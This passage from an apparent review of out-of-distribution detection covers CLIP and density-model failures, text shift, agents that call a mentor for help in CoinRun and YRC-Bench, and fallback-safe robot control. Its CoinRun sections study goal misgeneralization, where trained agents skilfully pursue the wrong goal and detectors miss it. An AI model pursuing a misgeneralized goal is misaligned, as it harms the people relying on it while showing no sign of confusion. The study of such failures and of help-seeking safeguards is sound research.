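
S(x) = Σ a(x, negative labels) / [Σ a(x, familiar labels) + Σ a(x, negative labels)]

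If an image has a similarity of 0.30 to the only familiar label and 0.32 to the only negative one, the score is already 0.88. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight models on the mislabeled ImageNet images. Without negative labels, the models missed 78% of the images on average. They missed 75% with negative labels from a general dictionary, and 59% with about 19,600 close relatives of the familiar classes suggested by a language model. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the average fell to 14%.

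The models can therefore recognize most of these objects once someone has named them, but detectors are needed mainly because designers can't name every unfamiliar object in advance. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) also criticizes this dependence on negative labels and stand-in unfamiliar data, and proposes a method that uses only familiar data. Specialized images are another difficulty. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), three detectors based on CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, generally did worse than specialized detectors on a task involving almonds.

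### Missing features and irrelevant ones

Li and colleagues argue that better scores won't solve the problem, because a classifier trained only on familiar classes may not represent what makes an input new. To find out how much information the features contain, they trained an "oracle" for each of four ImageNet classifiers. Each oracle is a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do. They then tested the oracles on new images from the same two sources. On hard sets such as ImageNet-OOD, the oracles still couldn't cleanly separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible. That is a little too strong, since a curved boundary or features from an earlier layer might do better, but a detector that hasn't trained on the unfamiliar images will usually do worse than the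 oracle.

The dogs that looked like cats to a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks are an extreme case. That classifier labeled 95% of familiar images correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. A classifier's outputs can fail in the same way. Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, and it labeled dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it labeled real trucks.

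Even when the features contain the difference, a distance score mixes it with hundreds of irrelevant features. Li and colleagues looked for the directions in which familiar and unfamiliar features varied most, kept the best 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, and recomputed the Mahalanobis score. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformer models, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose the directions, and the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

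Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured the same obstacle in another way and found that fitted detectors had mostly learned to recognize a particular dataset. They fitted linear detectors to the features of 11 ImageNet classifiers. Fitting on half of an unfamiliar dataset and testing on the other half gave an average AUROC of 0.989. Fitting on four unfamiliar datasets and testing on a fifth gave 0.917, not far above the 0.891 of a score that needs no unfamiliar data. With CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs, the same change lowered the AUROC from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 of the score that needs no unfamiliar data.

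The first result also qualifies what Li and colleagues found. On the standard test sets, a linear detector that has seen examples separates familiar from unfamiliar features almost perfectly, so missing features can't explain most of the failures there. The larger difficulty is knowing which direction to look in. Lee and Kang give a formula for what a linear detector loses when it meets a new dataset:

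loss in separation = ‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

Here Δ is the displacement from the average familiar features to the new dataset's average features, measured relative to their normal variation. θ is the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the datasets used for fitting. If Δ has length 3 and cos θ is 0.5, the detector loses half of the available separation. It loses nothing if all unfamiliar inputs lie in the same direction, but a designer has little reason to expect this. Choosing a single constant on a designated validation set caused no such loss, so light tuning appears safe.

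Output-based scores also work poorly on familiar photographs that contain objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues compared only such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6. An agent that relied on such a score would tend to ask for help when it faced a familiar but cluttered counter. Several classifiers made the opposite error, assigning as much confidence to pictures of stripes, which belong to none of their classes, as to ordinary familiar images.

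### The usual remedies

Combining features and logits might help if scores based on each failed on different inputs. Adding a Mahalanobis score to a softmax score helped for some models on Textures, but on iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD it gave no clear advantage, and ViM wasn't consistently better either.

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain on a collection of unfamiliar images. In Li and colleagues' tests, it improved detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which looked very different from the images used for training. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that outlier data helps mainly when the test images resemble it. In Li and colleagues' tests, outlier exposure also reduced the classifier's accuracy on familiar objects with covariate shift by more than 10%. An agent trained this way may therefore call for help more often partly because it has become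 less competent.

Adding an explicit "something else" class has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It correctly placed bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

Their evidence that disagreement scores get worse as the amount of familiar data grows comes from a Bayesian version of a network's last layer, not from an ensemble of separately trained networks. Disagreement within a real ensemble may still be a useful signal, but developers shouldn't expect it to improve as they collect a larger number of familiar examples.

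Scale helps more than these remedies do, but slowly. On ImageNet-OOD, the softmax baseline missed 77% of the images with a ResNet-50 and 56% with the largest DINOv2 model. The largest-logit score missed 80% and 45%, respectively. Even with that DINOv2 model, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below 100%, and ordinary detectors did worse.

### Why a density model can prefer unfamiliar images

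A density model seems to avoid these problems because it doesn't depend on a classifier's features. In the classic experiment, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a generative model, on the animal and vehicle photographs in CIFAR-10 (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018). The model assigned higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to new photographs from CIFAR-10. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension, where lower means more likely, and the CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464.

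Each image has 3,072 color values, so the difference amounts to about 3,300 bits. On average, the model assigned the house numbers a density roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times as high. The same thing happened when they trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other kinds of generative model. Averaging five copies of Glow changed almost nothing. However, a model trained on house numbers didn't assign higher density to animals and vehicles than to house numbers.

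Even a perfect model can give unfamiliar inputs a higher density than familiar ones. Suppose familiar inputs have 3,072 independent values, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log-density of an input x is then a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, and ‖x‖² averages 3,072 for familiar inputs. If unfamiliar inputs have the same mean but half the standard deviation, their ‖x‖² averages 768, so their log-density is higher on average by (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152. The density is highest at the input whose values are all zero, but familiar inputs almost never come near that point because the region around it is tiny compared with the region where they lie.

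Nalisnick and colleagues showed that real images fit this pattern. For two datasets with the same mean, they approximated the difference in average log-likelihood as

½ Tr[H (Σ_unfamiliar − Σ_familiar)]

where Σ is each dataset's covariance matrix, Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and H contains the second derivatives of the model's log-density. In a simplified version of Glow, H makes the expression positive whenever the unfamiliar images vary less. The house-number pictures did vary less in all three color channels. Fading the photographs toward gray also raised their likelihood, and images of a single flat color scored highest of all. A robot that used such a score might treat thick fog or a blank wall as the most familiar thing it had ever seen.

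*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) replies that the effect is strongest in certain architectures and weaker in some more flexible ones, and that a simple multidimensional bell curve is highly competitive with the deep models. Newer architectures still have the problem. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer, a type of image generator, trained on ImageNet. It detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on Textures, whose images it could often reconstruct accurately from noisy versions.

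A detector could instead flag inputs with unusually high density as well as those with low density. In the bell-curve example, this would catch the all-zero input, because its length is far from typical. But the designer still has to decide which properties matter, because the same input would look typical if the detector checked the average of its values instead of its length.

### New topics and new meanings in text

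Text makes it easier to separate a change of topic or style, a form of covariate shift, from a change of meaning. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora et al., 2021) compared two detectors on both. One was the softmax baseline, applied to a language model trained to classify texts. The other was a density score based on how predictable each word was to GPT-2, an early text generator. The first four rows below cover ordinary pairs of datasets, and the last three cover texts designed to expose a classifier's weaknesses.

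| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Softmax AUROC | Density AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five categories of news | Other categories of news | 0.789 | 0.602 |
| Four categories of Wikipedia text | Other categories | 0.888 | 0.754 |
| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | 0.575 | 0.987 |
| Image captions | Sentence pairs from other genres | 0.756 | 0.967 |
| Sentence pairs | Pairs with high word overlap but no implication | 0.550 | 0.983 |
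| Sentence pairs | Pairs that differ by an antonym | 0.553 | 0.045 |
| Film reviews | The same reviews, minimally edited to reverse the opinion | 0.637 | 0.535 |

In 11 of 12 pairs, the softmax score was better at detecting new categories, and the density score was better at detecting new topics and styles. A classifier's confidence depends mainly on the words that help it choose a label. A density model's score depends on every word, so a change of subject can hide a change of meaning or be mistaken for one.

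An AUROC of 0.045 means that the density score almost always ranked the unfamiliar pairs as more familiar. In the antonym pairs, the second sentence repeats most of the first, and language models assign high probability to repetition. As with the gray images, simple inputs are easy to predict even when they are unusual. The edited reviews are more worrying for agents. Neither detector did much better than guessing on them, and changing a few words can also reverse what an instruction requires while leaving its topic and style intact.

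GPT-2 and the classifiers in this study were small by current standards. Li and colleagues later tested a larger classifier, BART, which judged relationships between sentences with 96% accuracy. On image captions, it missed about 95% of the unfamiliar pairs at a 5% false-alarm rate, no better than raising alarms at random.

### Detecting errors instead of novelty

Missing those captions may not have been a meaningful failure. In Arora and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained on short film reviews classified 93.8% of them correctly, and 94.4% of the business reviews. Its confidence barely distinguished the two kinds of review, which was appropriate because it was about equally accurate on both. A detector that flagged every business review would have interrupted a classifier that was working well.

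The same reply applies to images. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, redrawn and newly collected pictures of familiar classes to the familiar test set, near-OOD AUROCs fell by more than 0.10 for most methods. They count alarms on such pictures as mistakes, but many of those alarms would have stopped a wrong answer, because the classifier's accuracy was only 54% on the enlarged set, down from 76% on the original.

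Li and colleagues first recommend deciding whether a system should work correctly under a shift or detect it. For noisy images or images from a new hospital's scanner, they prefer a model that still works correctly. For new kinds of things, they recommend pretraining on many classes, and adding a "something else" class only if its examples represent what the system will meet. They advise caution with ensembles when familiar data are plentiful. In the long run, they want methods that estimate the probability that an input came from a different distribution. But the learnability theorems show that this can't work without assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs, and their recommendation doesn't include any.

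Trying to detect errors doesn't remove the difficulty either, because classifiers make some errors with high confidence. The sentence pairs with high word overlap were built to exploit one cause of such errors, which is relying on shared words to judge whether two sentences agree. The density score detected those pairs easily, with an AUROC of 0.983, so a developer who kept only the error detector would have lost the only score that worked on them.

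## Simulated agents that can call for help

A detector that separates familiar from unfamiliar images may still fire too late to help an agent. Researchers can test for this directly in video games and robot simulators by running an agent through thousands of tasks, giving it a mentor that answers instantly, and counting how often a call for help changes the outcome.

### The agent that runs past the coin

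The best-known test uses CoinRun, a two-dimensional game in which an agent starts at the left, crosses gaps and avoids enemies. The only reward is 10 for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still crossing gaps and avoiding enemies competently.

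Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the unfamiliar levels but uses them for the wrong goal. In a capability failure, the agent instead stops doing anything sensible. Goal misgeneralization can be more dangerous, since a skilled agent can reach harmful states that an incompetent one would reach only by accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment to explain the problem.

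The formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the agent's whole run through a level. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward function R, and the other is that it was following a policy nobody had optimized for anything. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), where p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

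Here η(R) is the prior probability of each reward function, and p_dev is the same kind of average over unoptimized policies. A run that clears every gap and ends at the wall is much more likely under the goal "reach the right-hand end" than under arbitrary button presses. The definition also suggests that this failure is hard to detect because the agent's behavior shows no sign of confusion.

Sometimes the training data do not determine which goal is right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 counted trials. Training had rewarded color and shape equally, so the agent had no basis for choosing between them, just as the coffee robot has no basis for deciding whether to protect the vase.

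An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Most of the standard agent's successes are therefore weak evidence of its goal. They also limit how much a mentor can improve the score.

More varied training can prevent the failure. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent's behavior by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, however, agents kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

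These remedies require training levels in which the coin is not at the wall. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a training method that doesn't require those levels to be identified in advance, but they must be available for training and have a reliable reward. If no such levels exist before deployment, the paper points to a different approach, in which the agent asks for help.

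### Asking at the wall

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested that approach in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the wall and a second, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever its novelty score passed a threshold, the mentor chose the action for that step.

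Five of the scores came from the agent's action probabilities: the largest probability, the largest logit, the probability and logit of the action the agent picked, and the entropy. Trinh and colleagues set each threshold at a percentile of the scores from the training levels. They did not penalize asking for help in the reward, and they compared methods by how often the agent reached the coin at a given rate of asking for help.

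Asking for help based on any of the five scores worked better than never asking, even when the agent asked very rarely, and no score was significantly better than the others. But the agent rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level. It asked most often after it had reached the wall, when the right moment to ask had already passed.

The rates of asking for help also suggest that these scores responded weakly to the moved coin. A threshold that flagged the least confident 20% of steps in training flagged close to 20% of steps in the new levels. If moving the coin had made the agent much less sure of its actions overall, the threshold should have flagged clearly more steps in the new levels. The comparison is rough because the mentor's actions also changed which situations the agent met.

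Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, which scores an input by its distance from the center of the familiar data. They applied it to the raw image and to the agent's internal features. It worked better on the features than on the raw image, where it barely improved on the action-based scores, possibly because the coin takes up few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters.

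None of these methods beat asking for help at random. An agent that asked with a fixed probability at every step did significantly better than the action-based scores and about as well as Deep SVDD. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent has passed the coin. If passing it takes ten steps and the agent has a 20% chance of asking at each one, the chance that the mentor controls at least one of those steps is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and a single well-timed jump may be enough. An agent that asks only at the wall gets no help during those ten steps.

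Deep SVDD on the agent's features also triggered requests for help throughout the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no link between those requests and the appearance of the coin. Its good result therefore doesn't show that it detected the change, though without the random baseline a reader could easily have concluded that it did.

### What the agent's features left out

To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two meta-policies on the levels with moved coins. At each step, a meta-policy chooses only whether the agent or the mentor acts. Designers couldn't train one this way for a real deployment, because it requires practice on situations that are supposed to be unforeseen. Both meta-policies did far better than every detector and the random baseline, and better than the mentor playing alone.

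They had learned different strategies:

| Input to the meta-policy | Steps on which it asked, coin present | Steps on which it asked, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The meta-policy that received the raw image consistently called the mentor when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The meta-policy that received the agent's features called the mentor near ledges, to determine whether and how far to jump. Many of the coins in its training levels were on ledges, so this strategy often reached the coin without any information about its location.

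Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin. During training the wall was always next to the coin, so an agent could earn full reward without learning to recognize the coin. No score computed from such features could detect that the coin was in the wrong place. The image classifier whose features for dogs overlapped with those for cats had the same weakness, but this agent developed it even though its reward depended on the coin.

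The evidence for the conclusion is indirect. A meta-policy may not use information in its input if another strategy earns nearly as much reward, and asking at ledges evidently earned a lot. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to tell from the features whether a coin is on the screen. The raw-image result is firmer. It shows that the image contains enough information to ask at the right time, so missing information can't explain why Deep SVDD failed on raw images. Nothing in Deep SVDD's training indicated that a few yellow pixels mattered more than a new background.

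Trinh and colleagues go further and argue that the training algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning method), fails to capture parts of the world that aren't immediately relevant to reward. One game with one perfectly misleading cue is weak support for such a general claim, but it is enough to show that high reward in training is not evidence that an agent's features cover what its designers care about.

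### When the mentor keeps control

In the 2024 experiment, each request gave the agent one step of help, so late requests are nearly useless. If the agent asks at the wall, the mentor can move it one step back toward the coin, but the agent may then run to the wall again.

A follow-up by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026), *Getting by goal misgeneralization with a little help from an expert*, changed this rule so that the mentor keeps control until the level ends after one request. Plaut, a coauthor, explains that the researchers care most about high-stakes uses, where a mentor should take over whenever there is substantial uncertainty. The paper was under submission when Plaut summarized it, and it is not listed in *Publications* by LIRA Lab, a coauthor's research group.

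The two best triggers were now the largest action probability, which random asking had beaten in 2024, and a rule that asks with a fixed probability q at every step. Deep SVDD and an ensemble did not beat the random baseline.

"Random" means different things in the two studies, so their results are easy to misread. In the 2024 study's random baseline, the agent asked for help with a fixed probability on every step. Czempin and colleagues call that rule a heuristic. In their random baseline, a random choice at the start of each level determines whether the mentor takes over the whole level, so the average reward lies on a straight line between the agent's and the mentor's. A method that falls below this line chooses levels less well than random selection would.

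When one request is final, asking with a fixed probability on every step works like a clock. The chance that the agent has asked within n steps is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.5%, an agent that reaches the coin in 50 steps has a 22% chance of having called the mentor by then, and one still playing after 500 steps has a 92% chance. The agent therefore gets help mostly on levels that are going badly, even though the rule uses no information about the screen. Plaut describes the reason for calling as the agent having worked on a task for a while without solving it.

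The same rule change probably explains why the largest action probability performed better. If it still triggers mostly at the wall, the mentor now has the rest of the level to go back for the coin, so triggering late does less harm. The results could improve even if the score itself is no better than in 2024.

Plaut points out that the clock-like rule works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. This rule had the best result, but it waits for evidence of failure, so it would act too late in a situation where the first failure is the vase breaking. Even with harmless failures of this kind, no method had more than moderate success. Average rewards ranged only from roughly 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, so the choice of trigger affects only a small share of levels.

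Plaut suspects that established detectors fail here because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those studied in the OOD detection literature. In image-benchmark terms, it resembles a near-OOD input in which every object is familiar and only the arrangement is new.

### Nineteen environments instead of one

CoinRun could be an unusual case, so YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), a benchmark from Danesh and colleagues, covers many more tasks. It includes 3 grid mazes from MiniGrid, 11 video games from Procgen and 5 tasks from CLIPort, in which a simulated robot arm follows natural-language instructions. The agent masters one set of tasks and then faces others, such as larger mazes, harder levels or blocks in new colors. In the mazes and games, the mentor is an agent trained on the new tasks. The robot arm's mentor is a program with rules written for each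 task.

The benchmark charges for help. On each step when the mentor acts, the reward is

R(s, a) − α R̄

where R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, and R̄ is the mentor's average total reward divided by the average number of steps it takes. The user chooses α, between 0 and 1, to say how expensive help is. At α = 1, an agent that hands over every step earns about zero on average, because the charges cancel the mentor's whole reward.

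Suppose a task lasts 100 steps and the mentor earns a reward of 8, so R̄ is 0.08. An agent that never asks for help earns 4, and one that asks on the right 30 steps earns 7 before subtracting the penalty for asking.

| Strategy | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Always ask | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask on 30 steps | 6.4 | 5.8 | 4.6 |

Because users will disagree about α, Danesh and colleagues test each method at six values, plot its average reward against α, and report the area under the curve. This metric favors methods that do well across a range of α, but it counts a mistake only as lost reward. A user who fears one irreparable error more than many long delays would need a different metric.

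Danesh and colleagues trained and tested more than 2,600 policies for deciding who acts, using 23 methods. The methods included fixed rules, random asking, five scores based on the agent's action probabilities or logits, and Deep SVDD with various inputs. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Random asking, with its rate tuned on familiar tasks, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, so the CoinRun result was not unique to that game.

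The scores based on action probabilities or logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, most clearly in the video games and the robot tasks. Danesh and colleagues advise developers to prefer these scores, which take little compute, unless they expect a mismatch between how the environment looks and what the task requires. The comparison is weaker evidence about OOD detection in general, because Deep SVDD was the only dedicated OOD detector tested. Nearest-neighbor and Mahalanobis scores, which often beat simpler scores on some image benchmarks, might have done better or worse.

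Bigger mazes and harder levels mainly test whether the agent is skilled enough. An agent that can't find the way through may well spread its probability over several actions, which these scores can detect. The CoinRun agent that runs to the wall has no trouble finding its way. Results from YRC-Bench are therefore better evidence about failures of capability than about misgeneralized goals.

### Is one threshold too simple?

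In Danesh and colleagues' framework, a method first proposes candidate policies for calling the mentor and then selects one. If the method uses a novelty score, the candidates are different thresholds on that score. A poor result can come from bad candidates or from a bad choice among them. To tell these causes apart, Danesh and colleagues replaced the proposal and selection steps one at a time.

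First they selected candidates by testing them on the new tasks with the real mentor, instead of on familiar tasks with an undertrained agent. This gave each score a nearly optimal threshold. It helped noticeably in CoinRun and BossFight, another of the video games, but changed little in most environments. Then they replaced the thresholds with controllers trained by reinforcement learning on the new tasks, and performance rose substantially in 10 of the 19 environments.

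Danesh and colleagues conclude that thresholds on a single score are too restricted a class of strategies. A threshold leads to the same decision in any two situations with the same score, so it can't express what the raw-image meta-policy did in CoinRun, which was to ask for help when a coin was in view and the level wasn't over. An agent might also need to ask early in one kind of task and late in another, even when the scores are the same.

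The first replacement supports this conclusion well, since even a nearly ideal threshold usually left a gap. In the second, the trained controllers could express richer strategies, but they had also practiced on the new tasks with the real mentor, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from practice. A developer with only familiar tasks could train an equally rich controller, but it would have no data from which to learn that a coin in mid-level matters. The learnability theorems also suggest caution, since a larger class of detectors doesn't supply the missing assumption about unfamiliar inputs.

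Choosing thresholds on familiar tasks may also look more reliable than it is. Methods that did so collectively outperformed the others in 14 of the 19 environments. But Danesh and colleagues excluded environments where they couldn't train a weak agent that did badly enough on the familiar tasks to stand in for the real agent on the new ones. They had observed that their selection procedure worked poorly in many of these environments. The procedure also requires a rough estimate of how well the agent performs on the new tasks, which developers may not have until after deployment.

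### When the rules of the world change

Detectors in reinforcement learning have done better when the environment behaves differently. In *Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning agents with probabilistic dynamics models* (2023), Haider, Roscher and colleagues define unfamiliarity as a severe disturbance of the process that produces states and rewards. Their detector predicts the next state with an ensemble of models and flags steps where the predictions are poor. It detected such disturbances better than existing methods from related fields.

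This may work because the agent can compare its predictions with what happened at every step, without having to recognize what is new. If a robot's load suddenly doubles, for example, nearly every movement ends somewhere other than where the models predict. Even small changes can be detected over several steps. Suppose a change shifts the prediction error by only half of its usual standard deviation, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. One step then separates the changed environment from the original one with an AUROC of 0.64. Averaging the error over 4 steps raises the AUROC to 0.76, and averaging over 25 steps raises it to 0.96.

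A wait of 25 steps may be too long, and the calculation depends on the errors being large or consistent enough to show up in an average. In *Rethinking out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) added disturbances that were correlated over time, so the sequence was abnormal even when single steps looked ordinary. Leading detectors missed these disturbances, but a detector that extracted features from the whole time series of the agent's observations found them reliably.

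These detectors catch changes that repeatedly show up in the agent's observations, either because its actions have different effects or because something disturbs its sensors. Detecting such changes doesn't require knowing the purpose of the task. Danesh and colleagues note that much of the earlier work on unfamiliar environments concerned changes like these.

Moving the coin leaves almost no such trace. The agent runs, jumps and lands exactly as it did in training, so a model of its movements still predicts them correctly. If the agent jumps over the coin, the model's first large prediction error comes at the wall, where every successful training level ended but this one doesn't. A detector of changed dynamics could fire there, but that would be as late as the scores based on action probabilities. Such detectors are a good safeguard against worn joints and failing sensors, but they are poor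 at catching a change in what the agent should do when the physics stays the same.

### Tireless mentors and harmless mistakes

The mentors in these experiments are programs that respond within the same step and can take over for a single frame of a game. A human mentor can tire and would need time to understand the situation before taking over. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that simulated mentors may not reflect the variability and biases of people. Their benchmark also applies the same penalty to every step of help, although interrupting a surgeon, for example, is more disruptive at some moments than at others.

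Random asking does well in CoinRun, where it especially benefits from a mentor who can take over for isolated steps throughout a level. Such frequent interruptions would exhaust a person, so Trinh and colleagues list longer periods of help as future work. They also suggest that the agent should learn from the mentor's actions. An agent that did so might need to ask about misplaced coins only a few times, but in both CoinRun studies the agent started every level with the same policy.

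The three help-seeking studies also share four authors (Trinh, Danesh, Khanh and Plaut) and much of their experimental design. All three found that asking for help at random is hard to beat, but this result would be more convincing if an unconnected group had also found it with other detectors and human mentors.

The most important factor may be that mistakes in CoinRun are mild. An agent that runs to the wrong place loses some time and perhaps the coin. Plaut proposes changing the game so that the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal. A request for help made after touching the wall would then come too late, and a timer would help only if it happened to run out before the agent got there. A trigger would have to respond to the coin itself, which only the meta-policy trained on raw images from the test levels has clearly done.

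## Robots and vehicles with fallback modes

In CoinRun, the mentor can take over within a single frame, and waiting does no harm. But a flying drone has momentum, and when its detector fires it may be above a road where it can't land. Some roboticists therefore design the detector and controller together, so that the robot goes only where its fallback would still work.

### Keeping a fallback within reach

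*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) builds on model predictive control (MPC), a standard method in robotics. A robot using MPC predicts its motion over the next few seconds, chooses the best plan, carries out only the first action, and then plans again.

One method is for robots that use a neural network to interpret camera images but have other sensors that keep working when the network fails. A drone might get its position from the camera, and its speed and tilt from internal sensors. Designers first choose a recovery set, which contains states where a simple policy can keep the robot safe indefinitely using only the reliable sensors. For example, a drone that has landed in a field and switched off its motors no longer needs to know its position.

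At every step, the robot computes a nominal plan that pursues the task and a fallback plan that reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, using only the reliable sensors. The fallback plan must work for any wind within known limits and any camera error the designers consider tolerable. Both plans must begin with the same action, so the robot still has a working fallback after taking it. If the detector fires at the next step, the robot finishes the previous fallback plan, because a new plan would depend on a position estimate that may be wrong.

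Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot stays within its safety limits if a fallback exists at the start and the detector fires no later than the first intolerable error. If designers tolerate larger errors, the robot switches to the fallback less often, but it must leave more room for error in normal operation.

Two drone simulations illustrate why the fallback needs planning. In one, the drone had to cross a strip of ground, such as a busy road, where landing was unsafe. A baseline controller looked for a fallback only after its vision failed, and it crash-landed in the strip. Fallback-Safe MPC slowed down before the strip and crossed only once it had found a way to land on the far side. In the other simulation, the drone lost its vision while coming in to land, which made landing dangerous. A controller designed as if vision never failed hit the ground, while Fallback-Safe MPC flew up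 and away. Both simulations used a perfect detector, so they test the planning but not the trigger.

### Calibrating the trigger

Real detectors make mistakes, and conformal calibration limits how often they miss a fault. Designers run the robot many times while recording its true position. In each run they find the first moment when the network's error exceeds the tolerable limit, and they save the novelty score at that moment. Suppose this gives n fault scores. During deployment, the robot counts how many of them are higher than its current score. If that number is G, then leaving ties aside, it raises the alarm when

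(G + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 1 − δ

where δ is the risk the designers accept.

With 19 recorded faults and δ = 0.1, the alarm sounds when at most 17 recorded scores are higher than the current one, so the threshold is the second-lowest fault score. If a new fault comes from the same distribution as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses the fault only if its score is in one of the two lowest places, which has a 2 in 20, or 10%, chance. The theorem's general bound for n recorded faults is slightly looser, at δ + 1/(n + 1), or 15% here.

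Percentile thresholds set on familiar data limit false alarms, whereas this threshold limits misses. Even if scores were unrelated to faults, the detector in the example would still miss only 10% of faults, but it would also raise an alarm on 90% of ordinary inputs. To guarantee a 1% risk of missing a fault, designers need at least 100 recorded faults. With fewer, the detector has to raise an alarm on every input.

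The calibration assumes that runs are independent and come from the same distribution as deployment. Successive camera images within a run are not independent, so the method takes only one score from each run. If deployment differs from calibration, the bound grows by the total variation distance between the two distributions of faults, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much they differ. Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can bound this distance tightly without further assumptions. They have in mind a developer who expects a particular change, such as moving an aircraft trained on American runways to Europe, and runs some trials there first. The guarantee therefore covers conditions that are unfamiliar to the network but not to its designers. It does not cover a kind of fault that never occurred in the trials, as in the vase example.

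The main test used a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The aircraft's network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings. In an earlier demonstration, rain began after 20 seconds, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs. The novelty score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. Sinha and colleagues calibrated the trigger on 100 runs with varied weather and tested it on 900 more. The miss rate stayed below the theoretical bound at every setting. The false alarm rate, measured on runs without any intolerable error, was close to zero even when the accepted risk was as low as 5%.

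With a guaranteed risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which it braked would otherwise have ended in failure. In the rest, it would have stayed on the runway without braking, so an alarm can correctly detect a network error that would not have caused harm. These unnecessary stops end the task, because the method has no way to resume it after switching to the fallback.

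### Asking a language model whether the scene matters

A recovery set excludes only the hazards that designers have described mathematically, so a flat roof within reach may qualify as a landing site even when it is on fire. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with AESOP, a system that combines a fast detector with a slow language model.

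The fast detector turns a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with stored embeddings of the robot's past experience. In one version, the novelty score is the negative of the highest cosine similarity. If the score passes the threshold, a large language model reads the description and decides whether to continue or use one of several prepared fallbacks. Meanwhile, the controller keeps all the fallbacks available by requiring their plans to be identical until the latest time the model's answer could arrive. This usually slows the robot down.

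In 500 simulated drone deliveries, AESOP always reached the landing site the language model chose. A version of Fallback-Safe MPC that ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and a controller that started planning only after the danger appeared succeeded in 15%. These rates don't measure whether the model's choice was right. In a separate test on text descriptions of unusual scenes for an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous scenes and 10% of the harmless ones.

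The simulation also assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. On a real drone's computer, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. At the simulated drone's average speed of about 2.5 meters per second, a drone would fly roughly 8 meters while waiting for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 47 meters while waiting for GPT-4. A designer can allow for a longer delay, but the robot must then keep its fallback options available for longer and makes less progress on its task.

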